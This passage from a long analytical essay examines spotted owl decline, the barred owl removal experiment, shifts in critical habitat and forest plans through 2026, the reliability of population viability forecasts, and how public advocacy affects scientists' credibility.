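Removing barred owls greatly improved spotted owl survival and had a weaker positive effect on spotted owls' movements and on the number of new birds joining the population. This fits the earlier finding that λ depends most on adult survival. Judging by the Six Rivers figures, a gap of 0.119 in λ would require a gap of about 12 percentage points in adult survival if nothing else differed.

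Some of that gap may reflect movement, since banding studies count owls that leave the study area as dead. Removing barred owls could raise apparent survival partly by letting adult spotted owls stay where they were. Treated areas might also have drawn young spotted owls from untreated areas nearby, which would exaggerate the difference. The untreated populations did fall faster than those in Franklin's joint analysis, where yearly declines ranged from about 2 to 9 percent. But barred owls had become more common by the time of the experiment, which could explain the faster decline equally well.

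Even allowing for some movement, the experiment is the strongest evidence in the dispute about what causes spotted owls to decline, because Wiens and colleagues studied a population in which people had deliberately changed one suspected cause. Earlier researchers had inferred the effects of logging by comparing places that also differed in many other ways.

### What the result means for the 1990 forecasts

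The owl models of the late 1980s and 1990 forecast what would happen if heavy logging continued. Most of that logging then stopped, and the main cause of the owl's recent losses seems to be competition from barred owls, which the models did not include. The owl's later decline therefore can't confirm those forecasts.

The experiment does not refute the forecasts either. Wiens and colleagues linked the largest changes in spotted owl populations over the two decades from about 2000 to barred owls. But biologists gathered the Six Rivers data in the 1980s, when barred owls were still scarce in northwestern California and could hardly have caused a large decline there.

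A small change to Lande's model shows how the two threats could combine. In the original, h is the suitable share of the landscape, k is the share that spotted owls would occupy if all of it were suitable, and the owls die out when h falls to 1 − k. Now suppose that barred owls hold a share c of the suitable sites and keep spotted owls out of them. Only h(1 − c) is left for spotted owls, so they die out when

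c = 1 − (1 − k)/h

The right-hand side is also the formula for the share of suitable sites that spotted owls would occupy without barred owls. Barred owls therefore need to take only as many sites as spotted owls would have used, not every site, because young spotted owls depend on vacant sites to find a home.

In the earlier example k was 0.8, which gives the results below.

| Suitable share of the landscape | Share of suitable sites barred owls must hold to eliminate spotted owls |
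|---|---|
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% |

Logging makes spotted owls easier to displace, and regrowing forest gives them some protection. But on these assumptions, if barred owls occupy 80 percent of the suitable sites, even a landscape made up entirely of suitable forest is not enough to sustain spotted owls, so protecting habitat can fail even when it is necessary.

The calculation is crude because it assumes that barred owls settle at random and harm spotted owls only by occupying sites. If barred owls also shorten spotted owls' lives, k would be lower and spotted owls would need more habitat than the table shows.

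Wiens and colleagues changed the number of barred owls but not the amount of forest, so their results don't show how little old forest spotted owls would need if people kept removing barred owls, or whether spotted owls would increase with more of it. Where barred owls were removed, spotted owls still declined by 0.2 percent a year, which is close to stable but not a recovery. To measure how barred owls and logging interact, researchers would have to compare logged and unlogged landscapes, each with and without removals.

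### Critical habitat and the two decisions of 2021

Even so, officials cited the barred owl when arguing about how much land to protect. The Endangered Species Act lets them exclude an area from critical habitat if the benefits of excluding it outweigh those of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result. The table shows how the spotted owl's critical habitat designation has changed.

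| Decision | Critical habitat (million acres) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 6.9 |
| 2008 | 5.3 |
| 2012 | 9.6 |
| January 2021 | 6.1, but this rule never took effect |
| November 2021 | 9.4 |

The Service based the 2012 designation partly on a simulation that followed individual owls across a map and, unlike the 1990 models, included encounters with barred owls. In August 2020, it proposed removing about 205,000 acres from the designation, and the public commented on that proposal. The final rule, which the Trump administration published five days before leaving office in January 2021, removed almost 3.5 million acres.

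The Biden administration delayed the rule and replaced it in November with one that removed about 204,000 acres of critical habitat. The Service said the January rule had relied on mistaken assumptions about the owl's condition and its need for habitat, particularly in relation to barred owls. The experiment supports the Service on this point, because it showed that barred owls greatly harm spotted owls but gave no reason to think that spotted owls could manage without a third of their critical habitat.

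No court had to rule on the January version, but it resembled the 1987 refusal to list the owl. In both cases, an administration reached a result that its own agency's biologists did not support. The Service had also found in December 2020 that the owl qualified for the more serious status of endangered, but said that other species had priority. The owl was still listed as threatened in July 2026, when Stevenson (2026), in *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections*, reported on new rules for threatened species.

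### The plan to kill barred owls

In August 2024 the Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. That maximum averages 15,000 a year, about six times as many as crews removed in the entire experiment. The plan doesn't require any landowner to take part.

The experiment is good evidence that removal works where crews keep doing it, but it doesn't show that such a large program would be practical. Barred owls from the surrounding forest can move into empty territories, so crews have to keep returning. If money or political support ran out after ten years, the spotted owls could lose what they had gained.

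Animal protection groups sued to stop the plan. Some opponents argue that it is wrong to kill one owl species for the sake of another. The experiment shows only what is likely to happen to spotted owls if nobody removes barred owls, not whether killing barred owls is wrong.

On October 29, 2025, the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution from Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana to overturn the barred owl program, which left it in force. In February 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Notice of Intent to Revise Resource Management Plans* (2026) listed barred owl management as one reason to reconsider the agency's forest plans.

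### New rules on habitat in 2026

Two sets of federal rules weakened habitat protection in July 2026 without changing the boundaries of the owl's critical habitat. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming an endangered animal, and for decades federal regulations counted serious damage to its habitat as harm. The Trump administration removed that definition on July 10. Scripps News' *Trump administration opens endangered species’ habitats to development* (2026) describes the change as eliminating a key protection against logging and other activities.

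The previous definition survived a Supreme Court challenge in 1995, in a case about the spotted owl's old forests. The Center for Biological Diversity cites that case in *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026) and accuses the administration of ignoring the precedent. The precedent is now weaker, however, because the Court upheld the definition as a reasonable reading of the statute under *Chevron*, which it has since overruled.

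The change probably matters most on private and state land, where logging often needs no federal approval. On federal land, agencies must still consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about whether their timber sales would jeopardize the owl or damage its critical habitat.

A week later the Service finalized two more changes. One ended the automatic extension of endangered species' protections to threatened species. When it proposed this change, the Service had said it would instead write separate rules for each threatened species. Stevenson notes that these rules could exempt developers whose activities harm habitat.

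Under the other change, officials must consider economic effects, national security and other factors when deciding whether to leave land out of critical habitat. The environmental group Defenders of Wildlife argued that this would force the Service to exclude land because of potential economic harm. These are general rules, so the owl's 2021 designation stands until the Service makes a new decision about it. But they would make it easier for a future administration to justify repeating the January 2021 cut.

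### The Bureau of Land Management's new plan

The government is also rewriting the forest plans. In 2016, the Bureau of Land Management replaced its part of the Northwest Forest Plan with separate plans for western Oregon. On February 19, 2026, it announced that it would replace those too. The new plans would cover about 2.46 million acres, mostly land that a 1937 law sets aside for sustained timber production and that earns revenue shared with the counties.

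OPB's *BLM proposes quadrupling allowed logging on millions of acres in western Oregon* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Land Management wants to sell about 1 billion board feet of timber a year. Loggers cut 267 million in 2025. The proposed amount is close to the average of 1.078 billion a year from 1960 to 1989, the decades before the owl was listed.

The bureau's preliminary alternative would manage the land for its maximum sustainable timber yield. It would exclude from harvest only land that Congress has reserved for other purposes, land that cannot sustain timber harvests, and strips 25 to 100 feet wide along streams. The Northwest Forest Plan had required strips of at least 300 feet along streams with fish. The excluded land makes up about 23 percent of the area, which leaves roughly 1.9 million acres for timber.

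The Bureau of Land Management cites the losses of the 1990s to explain why it wants more timber. The annual harvest fell from 704 million board feet in 1990 to less than 100 million by 1994, and the counties' timber receipts fell from more than $109 million in 1989 to $21 million in 1995. The bureau attributes these losses to the listing of the owl and of the marbled murrelet, a seabird that nests in old trees, but the listings are only part of the explanation. In 1992 Judge Frye stopped the bureau's sales in owl habitat because the bureau had not updated its environmental study, and her order did not depend on the listing.

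The bureau's evidence on wildfire is weaker. The bureau reports national averages for burned land and describes the 2018 Camp Fire in California, which covered 153,336 acres, of which the bureau managed 4,070. None of these figures shows how often the bureau's forests in western Oregon burn, or whether more logging there would reduce the danger.

The notice also lists the barred owl as a reason to revise the plans but doesn't explain how the barred owl should affect the amount of logging. If the bureau argued in the final plan that removing barred owls makes old forest less important to spotted owls, it would be relying on a claim that Wiens and colleagues did not test. The bureau has to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before it adopts a plan, so that question could again come before a judge.

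The bureau will also reconsider its areas of critical environmental concern, where special rules protect scenery, wildlife or other features. *Facing Disaster* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group Coast Range Association, reports that the local press covered this part of the announcement and that supporters called about places such as Alsea Falls. The bureau planned no public meetings for the first round of comments.

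### The amendment to the Northwest Forest Plan

The U.S. Forest Service still manages its land in the owl's range under the 1994 plan. It began work on an amendment in December 2023 and published a draft in November 2024, according to the agency's *Northwest Forest Plan Amendment*. The amendment covers 19 million acres of national forest. The agency's *About the Northwest Forest Plan Amendment* lists its aims as reducing severe wildfire, making timber supplies more predictable, and involving tribes more closely in managing the land.

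The 2024 draft would have allowed more logging of some kinds in 17 national forests, as Bloomberg Law's *USDA to Scrap Biden Draft That Saved Imperiled Owl for New Plan* (2025) reports. On October 27, 2025, the Forest Service said it would write a new version. Ehrlich's *USFS restarts effort to change decades-old Pacific Northwest forest policy* reports that timber groups largely welcomed the decision, and some wanted a complete overhaul of the 1994 plan.

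The new draft may change the "survey and manage" rules, which require staff to look for rare species before logging or prescribed burning. These searches often delay projects. The Biden administration had proposed limiting them near homes so that crews could do prescribed burns. Environmental groups fear that the new version will also limit searches in old forest, where many of the rare species live.

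The 2024 draft was prepared much more openly than the original plan. The scientists who prepared the 1993 options met in private, whereas the Forest Service held forums with tribes for the 2024 draft and had an advisory committee with tribal, environmental and timber industry members. Ryan Reed, a former committee member from the Hoopa Valley Tribe, told Ehrlich that tribes had been at the center of the work and that the decision to start again was disheartening. Travis Joseph, who represented timber interests on the committee, was optimistic about the new process.

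OPB (2025) reports that the public will have 90 days to comment on the new draft. As of March 31, 2026, the Forest Service expected to release the draft that summer and make a final decision in early 2028, according to a press release that Bagett (2026) reproduces. The agency had originally expected the amendment to take effect in March 2026.

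## How well population viability analysis predicts

The judges in the owl cases never had to decide whether population viability analysis (PVA) gives accurate forecasts, and around 1990 hardly anyone had compared its forecasts with what later happened. In 1994 a court in New South Wales, Australia, rejected conclusions from a PVA because of doubts about its reliability. Researchers have since tested the method in several ways and disagree about how far to trust it.

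### A test on 21 populations

Waiting to see whether an extinction forecast comes true can take a century, so Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000) tested forecasts against old records in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*. They used 21 animal populations, mostly birds and mammals, that biologists had studied closely for at least ten years. They estimated birth and death rates from the first half of each record, ran 500 simulations in each of five PVA programs, and compared the results with the second half.

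Only one of the populations had died out, so the team tested forecasts of "quasi-extinction", a fall below a chosen threshold size. For each population, they found the threshold that the program gave it a 50 percent chance of falling below. If the programs were right, about half the populations should have fallen below their thresholds. The team repeated the test for other probabilities.

| Forecast chance of falling below the chosen size | Populations expected to fall below it | Populations that did, depending on the program |
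|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.9 | 16 to 19 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 8 to 11 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 to 4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the programs did not consistently predict too many animals or too few. Brook and colleagues called PVA "a valid and sufficiently accurate tool" for managing endangered species.

The test was weaker than that conclusion suggests. With only 21 populations, four declines where one program predicted about two would not count as a significant difference. The test also measured accuracy only across the whole group. If ten of 20 populations had a 95 percent chance of a steep decline and the other ten had a 5 percent chance, a forecaster who knew nothing about them could give each one a 50 percent chance and expect ten declines. About ten would happen, so the forecaster would pass without knowing which populations were in danger. The owl dispute was about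 one subspecies, so accuracy on average was not enough.

A forecast for a single population can be very wrong. *The Use of Surrogate Data in Demographic Population Viability Analysis* compared a model of California sea lions with counts at three colonies. At one colony, the model predicted growth to about 4,400 females, with a 90 percent interval of 1,900 to 8,286, but the colony shrank to 334. At the other two, the model predicted only about a third of the females that were there at the end.

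Coulson, Mace and colleagues objected that the 21 populations were a biased sample, because biologists rarely have such good data on an endangered species. They argued that PVA can be accurate only if the data are extensive and reliable, and if birth and death rates either keep varying as they did before or change predictably. Catastrophes probably caused many past extinctions, but nobody can estimate their probability reliably. Brook and colleagues had already warned that their result might not hold if birth and death rates changed substantially. The forecasts they tested also covered only about 13 years on average, while the owl models ran for 100 years or more. Over that time the barred owl arrived, and the old birth and death rates no longer applied.

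### How much data a forecast needs

Even if conditions stay the same, a small error in the estimated growth rate compounds over a century. Suppose a population's yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and biologists have observed 25 yearly changes. The standard error of the average growth rate is 10/√25, or 2 points, so a population that looks stable could be shrinking or growing by 4 percent a year. After 100 years, 1,000 animals would become about 17 if shrinking at that rate and about 50,000 if growing.

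Ludwig in 1999, and Fieberg and Ellner in 2000, argued on similar grounds that most estimates of extinction risk are nearly meaningless. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give a formula for the smallest possible margin of error in a forecast based on population counts. If P is the estimated probability of quasi-extinction, T the length of the forecast in years and n the number of yearly changes that biologists have observed, the 95 percent interval runs from

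Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(P) − 1.96√(T/n)) to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(P) + 1.96√(T/n))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its center, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> reverses that calculation. The formula assumes perfect counts and treats the average growth rate as the only unknown. For a forecast of 100 years it gives these intervals:

| Years of data | Interval around an estimate of 5% | Interval around an estimate of 50% |
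|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 99.7% | 0% to 100% |
| 100 | 0% to 62% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% to 22% | 19% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 1% to 15% | 27% to 73% |

Fieberg and Ellner concluded that a reliable forecast needs five to ten times as many years of data as it covers. A 100-year forecast would therefore need 500 to 1,000 years of data.

The owl biologists estimated λ from survival and breeding rather than from counts, but they faced the same difficulty. The first estimate for Six Rivers had a 95 percent interval of 0.893 to 1.000. Over a century, the population would shrink to about 1/80,000 of its original size at the low end of that range and stay the same size at the high end.

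Holmes was more hopeful. In 2007 she and her colleagues analyzed more than 100 20-year records of vertebrate populations and found that many forecasts for the next 20 to 50 years had fairly narrow margins of error. Ellner and Holmes later found in their joint commentary that both sides had been right. When the estimated risk is between 25 and 75 percent, the margin of error is very wide, as the critics had said. But the populations in Holmes's records varied much less from year to year than those in the critics' examples, and few forecasts for such steady populations fall in that range.

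A population that shrinks by about 10 percent a year, with little variation from year to year, will almost certainly lose nine-tenths of its animals within 50 years, and 25 years of counts are enough to establish that. A decline of 1 percent a year is much harder to distinguish from stability, because the same counts give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The more optimistic of the two estimates for Six Rivers was a decline of about 1 percent a year.

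Ellner and Holmes also warned that these calculations cover only ordinary variation between years. They leave out habitat loss, inbreeding, climate change and the arrival of new predators or diseases.

### The vultures that did not die out

Few extinction forecasts have reached their predicted date, but one for the Egyptian vulture in Spain has. In 2009 Carrete and colleagues modeled the effect of wind turbines on this raptor. Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues (2025) report in *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?* that the model predicted a fall from 1,529 breeding pairs to none by 2021, but that year there were 1,612, an increase of about 5 percent. The model also predicted that the 33 pairs in Andalusia, the southern region that supplied its figures for turbine deaths, would disappear by 2018, but 28 remained in 2021.

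Ferrer and colleagues attribute the error partly to changes in births and deaths. Their figures come from Andalusia.

| | 2004–2008 | 2009–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Young raised per pair each year | 0.633 | 0.947 |
| Deaths at the monitored wind farms each year | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Adults killed by poison each year | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Poisoning fell after the regional government acted against farmers and hunters who put out poisoned bait for predators. Officials detected 205 cases in 2006 and 21 in 2019. At the wind farms, observers watched for large birds from dawn to dusk and telephoned the control office, which could stop a turbine within three minutes. Conservationists also began feeding some breeding pairs in 2017, which may explain part of the increase in young.

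The evidence for these causes varies in strength. The fall in turbine deaths could easily be chance. The averages amount to about 4 deaths in the first five years and 7 in the next 14, and if the true rate had never changed, at least 4 of those 11 deaths would still fall in the first five years about one time in three. The evidence for a reduction in poisoning looks stronger, but Ferrer and colleagues overstate its size. They use an average of 0.2 percent for the whole period to say that deaths from poison were 9.5 times lower than the 2009 model assumed. The average has to lie between 0.9 and 1.9 percent, so their figures support a fall of about half.

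They also criticize the 2009 model for relying on four years of data and assuming that every pair nesting within 15 kilometers of a wind farm faced the same danger. That distance came from only two dead breeding birds, which had nested about 6 and 15 kilometers from the turbines. Under that assumption, 389 pairs across Spain were at risk. But most deaths at wind farms happen at a few badly placed turbines, so the model probably exaggerated the danger to most of those pairs.

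Even these faults do not fully explain such an extreme forecast. To go from 1,529 pairs to fewer than one in 13 years, the population would have to shrink by about 43 percent a year. Even if no young birds joined it, 43 percent of the adults would have to die every year. Turbines and poison together killed only about 3 percent of Andalusia's adults a year when Carrete and colleagues gathered their data. Either the 2009 model contained another serious error or it did not predict extinction as early as Ferrer and colleagues say.

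Their own simulation did not predict especially well either. Using average births and deaths for 2004 to 2022, it projected growth of 2.4 percent a year with no risk of extinction. At that rate, Andalusia's 33 pairs would have become about 45 by 2021, but the number fell to 28. Unlike Brook and colleagues, they had also used data from the years they were trying to predict. The region held only about 2 percent of Spain's pairs, so changes there cannot explain why the national population grew.

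There is another reason to be cautious about the study. The Migres Foundation, one of the authors' affiliations, designed the protocol for recording deaths at the turbines. Ferrer and colleagues use the results to defend stopping turbines when birds approach, a method the 2009 paper had called ineffective for vultures like these.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Ferrer and colleagues credit the 2009 forecast with encouraging action against poison and turbine collisions. Such action can make a forecast fail even if the analysis behind it was good. Suppose a model correctly finds that a population will shrink by 10 percent a year if poisoning continues. If officials respond by stopping the poisoning and the population holds steady, the prediction looks wrong, but nobody observed what would have happened had the poisoning continued. Lande's owl forecast, which assumed continued heavy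 logging, went untested in the same way.

This explanation is only partly convincing for Spain. Andalusia's campaign against poison began in 2004, and from 2008 the wind farms had to stop turbines when birds approached. Because both measures came before the forecast, the warning may have strengthened them but cannot have started them.

A forecast of extinction may fail because people acted on the warning, but if that explanation were accepted every time, no forecast could be shown to be wrong. One check is to put the changes that actually occurred into the original model and see whether it then predicts what happened. For example, if officials stopped the poisoning of a species and the model still predicts extinction with that change included, their action doesn't explain the failed forecast. A better check is to leave some places unchanged for comparison, as the researchers did in the barred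 owl experiment.

### How two teams reached different wolf targets

Modelers can also reach very different answers before anyone knows the outcome. The two teams that planned the Mexican wolf's recovery set targets of 750 and 320 wolves. They disagreed most about the share of adult females that pair with a male, for which the first team used 50 percent and the second 77.6 percent. Carroll and colleagues found nine published studies, which averaged 68 percent and ranged from 36 to 97 percent, and concluded that the best figure lay between the two teams' figures. Some of the disagreement arose because researchers differ on whether to count females that pair but have no pups.

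The teams also used different limits for extinction risk. The first compared its results with a limit of 5 percent, while the second accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction within 100 years. Of 60 species whose recovery plans set a numerical limit, 73 percent had a limit of 5 percent. The four earlier plans with a 10 percent limit covered cave invertebrates, an abalone, a minnow and a fruit bat. Neither limit has a biological basis. If each of the 2,348 species then listed under the Endangered Species Act had a 5 percent risk of extinction, about 117 would be expected to die out.

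Carroll and colleagues suspect that the second team chose its inputs to produce a target already set. The target matched a number that the Fish and Wildlife Service had earlier negotiated with state agencies, mainly on social and economic grounds. To get that number from the model, the team needed fairly optimistic inputs, though each was plausible. The dates are consistent with the accusation, but three of the accusers had published the model behind the higher target. Someone who wanted more wolves could have chosen inputs in the same way, and the first team's figure for pairing was near the low end of the published studies.

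Their advice would make such choices easier to see. They want modelers to show how much each uncertain input changes the result, and agencies to decide openly how much risk is acceptable before a team starts work on a species. They also want agencies to answer the substance of outside reviewers' criticisms, which the existing rules did not require the Service to do before finishing the 2017 wolf plan.

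They also suggest turning an uncertain assumption into a condition. The first wolf plan would have kept the wolves protected until the rate at which people killed them fell below the rate used in the model. If the model assumed too little killing, protection would have lasted longer. The second plan dropped this condition because some parties objected to making recovery depend on changes in human behavior. A similar rule for the spotted owl might have allowed more logging only after adult survival had stayed above a stated level for several years.

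### Ranking options instead of predicting extinction

Many modelers reply to these criticisms that PVA is better at comparing options than at estimating the probability of extinction. If biologists underestimate survival by the same amount under two forest plans, they may predict a λ of 0.95 for one and 0.97 for the other when the true values are 0.98 and 1.00. Both predictions are too low, but they still rank the plans correctly.

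McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham (2003), in *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis*, found only two earlier case studies that supported this claim, one of them on the northern spotted owl. They tested it on 160 simulated species whose true risks they knew. For each species they generated a record of population sizes, estimated the model's inputs from that record alone, and used those estimates to choose between two kinds of management. One raised the growth rate by 5 percent, the other raised the number of animals the habitat could support by 50 percent, and each was the better choice for half the species.

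The model identified the better option 67 to 74 percent of the time with ten years of data, depending on how the team measured risk, and 92 to 93 percent of the time with 100 years. Predictions of the risk itself were much less reliable. For a quarter of the species, ten-year records gave estimates that ranged from almost no chance of extinction to near certainty.

A two-thirds success rate is better than chance, but it still means choosing the worse plan one time in three. The test was also easier than real modeling, because McCarthy and colleagues had generated the data with the model's own equation. They left out errors in counting animals and uncertainty about how crowding affects growth. Rankings can also be wrong when an error affects one option more than another. For example, a model that omits barred owls could not be used to compare removing them with protecting more forest.

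The ranking can also depend on which measure of viability the modeler uses. *A comparison of population viability measures* simulated 4,574 imaginary mammals and ranked them by eight such measures. Most gave similar orders, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. But growth rate had a correlation of only 0.08 with the chance of extinction within 100 years.

Much of the owl dispute was about λ, the annual rate of population change. λ is a poor way to compare extinction risk between populations of very different sizes. A population of 10,000 with a λ of 0.95 would still have about 59 animals after a century, while one of 50 with a λ of 0.99 would have about 18. The second population has the higher λ but is more likely to die out by chance before then. λ works better for comparing two plans for the same owls.

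Brook and colleagues argued that ranking the options is not enough, because conservation costs money and officials need to know whether the best option is good enough and whether its benefits justify the expense. Under US law, a ranking suits an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives, but it cannot settle a listing decision or satisfy the Forest Service's viability rule. If every plan would leave the owl with a poor chance of survival, even the best would break that rule.

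## What public disputes do to scientists' credibility

Few people check whether a scientist's forecasts come true, so credibility depends largely on how competent and fair the scientist seems at the time. The owl biologists needed credibility with judges, who could stop timber sales; with other scientists, who reviewed their papers; and with voters, whose representatives could change the law. A biologist could lose credibility with one of these groups and keep it with another.

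### Credibility with judges

Nobody seems to have measured how the dispute affected judges' trust in biologists, but the rulings give some evidence. The judges mostly asked whether an agency had answered its critics, so they seldom had to decide which scientist to believe. For instance, Dwyer could uphold the 1994 forest plan without judging the honesty or skill of Lande, who expected the plan to fail.

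Scientists' credibility in court may therefore be fairly robust. An agency could show that a critic had worked with the plaintiffs, as Lande had, and still have to answer the criticism. But a victory in court is weak evidence of what the public thought. Swedlow's argument that judges and scientists were the main policymakers is about their power, and scientists can have power without being widely trusted.

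### Credibility with other scientists

Scientists who enter a public dispute also risk their reputation among colleagues. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain in 2018. Some feared that advocacy would make people suspect them of slanting their research, and that suspicion alone could damage a career. They worried most about suspicion from other scientists, who judge whether research is sound. Some interviewees argued that scientists who accuse others of bias may simply dislike what the research implies. Many also thought they had a duty to speak up when others misused the evidence.

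Conservation biologists have argued for decades about what public disputes do to their credibility. In *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science* (2015), Horton, Peterson and colleagues analyzed 136 articles and book chapters published between 1976 and 2012. On average, 51 percent of the text they examined dealt with the danger that scientists would lose credibility, and 11 percent with the danger to biodiversity. The first figure is less surprising given that they had selected publications about the tension between science and advocacy. It also measures biologists' worry about losing credibility rather than any actual loss.

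*Science Scientists and Policy Advocacy* (2007) criticizes "normative science", meaning work that claims to be neutral but contains an unstated policy preference. This criticism applies directly to the owl plans. The 1991 panel's ratings came close to normative science because they mixed a legal standard with a biological forecast, though the panel's printed definitions let a careful reader separate the two. Biologists could similarly protect themselves from this criticism by publishing their analysis methods before seeing the results.

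The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an issue advocate, who narrows the policy choices to a favored one, from an honest broker, who sets out the range of choices. The 1991 panel acted mainly as an honest broker because it presented 14 alternatives. The Interagency Scientific Committee of 1990 looks more like an issue advocate because it proposed a single plan, but four agencies had set it up to write one. A scientist's role can therefore depend as much on the assignment as on the scientist. Messling and colleagues cite research suggesting that climate scientists may earn more public trust when they present policies as options instead of necessities.

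### What people in the Northwest thought

Five years after Dwyer upheld the forest plan, Steel, List and colleagues at Oregon State University asked people in the region what part scientists should play in such decisions. Their survey, published in *The role of scientists in the environmental policy process* (2004), covered 155 ecologists, 167 government land managers, 119 members of interest groups and 198 other citizens who had taken part in decisions about natural resources. Some of the ecologists worked at the H. J. Andrews forest in Oregon, whose scientists had helped to develop the Northwest Forest Plan. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed with each role.

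| Scientists should | Ecologists | Managers | Interest groups | Involved citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only report their results | 39 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| Interpret their results for others | 87 | 78 | 76 | 68 |
| Work with managers to apply their results | 77 | 90 | 84 | 83 |
| Advocate the policies they prefer | 16 | 8 | 46 | 36 |
| Make the decisions themselves | 4 | 7 | 26 | 21 |

In *Advocacy and Credibility of Ecological Scientists in Resource Decisionmaking*, Lach, List and colleagues (2003) asked citizens and ecologists whether ecologists should be advocates, and what affects their credibility if they are. The citizens were more than twice as likely as the ecologists to want scientists to advocate policies.

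Among the citizens in the 2004 paper, those who believed most strongly in objective science were more likely than others to want scientists to advocate policies (a correlation of 0.38) and to make the decisions (0.42). People who see science as objective might be expected to want scientists to stay neutral, but these citizens may have assumed that an objective scientist's policy advice would be objective too. The ecologists' belief in objective science had almost no connection with their views on advocacy.

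Steel and colleagues concluded that research scientists had credibility with the Northwest's public despite years of controversy. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked about science and scientists in general and not about the biologists who had worked on the owl. Of the citizens, 61 percent agreed that science provides objective knowledge. Support for advocacy rose with environmental concern. Someone who scored ten points higher on a 6-to-30 scale of environmental attitudes had more than three times the odds of wanting scientists to advocate policies. Some people may have wanted scientists to speak out because they expected to agree with them.

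A 2000 survey of 973 residents of Oregon and Washington suggests that trust in scientists varied with political ideology. In *Ideology and scientific credibility*, Steel, Lach and Satyal report how strongly respondents agreed that scientists are generally more objective than others involved in decisions about natural resources. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), liberals averaged 3.93 and conservatives 2.68. Conservatives were also more likely to think that scientists slant their findings to suit whoever funds the research.

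That is a large gap, but one survey can't show whether the owl dispute created it. The results for scientists in this paper also call for some caution. The ecologists' average score on whether science provides objective knowledge is 3.78 in the 2004 paper but about 2.8 in the later one, which uses the same survey. Steel, Lach and Satyal do not explain the difference.

A 2007 national survey allows a rough comparison with places that had no owl dispute. Steel, Lach and Warner, in *Science and Scientists in the U.S. Environmental Policy Process*, asked 355 ecologists whether scientists should advocate the policies they prefer. Their average agreement was 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.20 among the Northwest's ecologists seven years earlier. The dispute may have made the region's scientists wary of advocacy, but ecologists everywhere may have warmed to it in those seven years, and nobody surveyed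 the Northwest's ecologists before the dispute.

In Steel, Lach and Warner's averages, managers in the Northwest scored every active role for scientists lower than the national sample did, including working with managers to apply results (4.30 against 4.57). Steel, Lach and Warner nevertheless thought that the Northwest's managers had been more open to active roles than managers nationally, and suggested that years of lawsuits over the owl and other species had left them looking for "cover" from scientists. They may have got this idea because the Northwest's managers were keener than the region's ecologists on scientists working with managers to apply results.

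### Testing the effect of advocacy

In a survey, people's views of scientists are hard to separate from their politics and past experience. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to read about either a scientist who advocates a policy or one who does not.

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by a fictional scientist, Dr. Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers. In another he also proposed a mild law to warn the public, such as one requiring signs about hand washing. In the third he proposed a more controversial law, such as compulsory flu shots for all Americans. Readers then rated his expertise, honesty and concern for society on an eight-point scale. The table shows how each proposal changed his average rating compared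 with the version that only described the dangers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility in three cases and lowered it in one. Controversy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because readers found his controversial climate proposal almost as contentious as compulsory flu shots, yet it didn't lower his credibility. His ratings depended partly on whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public. Beall and colleagues also found that their questionnaire mistakenly offered eight buttons numbered only from 1 to 7. Since every group saw the same buttons, the mistake probably had little effect on the comparisons between groups.

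The owl reserves restricted what people could do, so they were more like compulsory flu shots than signs about hand washing. But Wilson's controversial proposal on severe weather was also a mandate, and it helped his credibility. Nobody could have predicted from these results how a plan to stop logging would affect the credibility of the biologists who wrote it.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) reports a national experiment in which advocacy did not significantly harm scientists' credibility. Messling and colleagues mention a possible exception for climate scientists who call for certain actions, such as building nuclear power plants.

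People also judge a scientist by whether a conclusion suits the values they think the scientist holds. Elliott, McCright and colleagues tested this in *Values in environmental research* (2017) with 494 Americans and a fictional expert on BPA, a chemical in plastics that may harm health. Some participants read that he prioritized public health, some that he prioritized economic growth, and some read nothing about his values. They then rated qualities such as his competence and honesty on a seven-point scale.

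Stating his values usually lowered the scientist's ratings, but much less when his conclusion went against those values. When he concluded that BPA was harmful, participants who favored public health rated him 0.63 points lower if he said he shared that priority than if he didn't mention his values. When he concluded that it was harmless, the difference was only 0.04 points. Participants who favored economic growth responded similarly to a scientist who said he shared their priority, rating him 0.82 points lower if he found BPA harmless and no lower if he found it harmful. Some of these comparisons involved only about 30 people for each version, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

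If the pattern holds, biologists employed by the agencies that sold timber would have been the most persuasive witnesses for the owl. Frye and Dwyer both drew on documents written by those agencies' staff. By the same reasoning, a biologist working for the timber industry would have gained credibility by reporting that owls needed old forest, as would one working with environmental groups who reported that owls could live without it.

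### Endorsing candidates and joining protests

Scientists can go beyond recommending a policy and endorse a candidate, as the journal *Nature* did when it backed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and told a random half of them about the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

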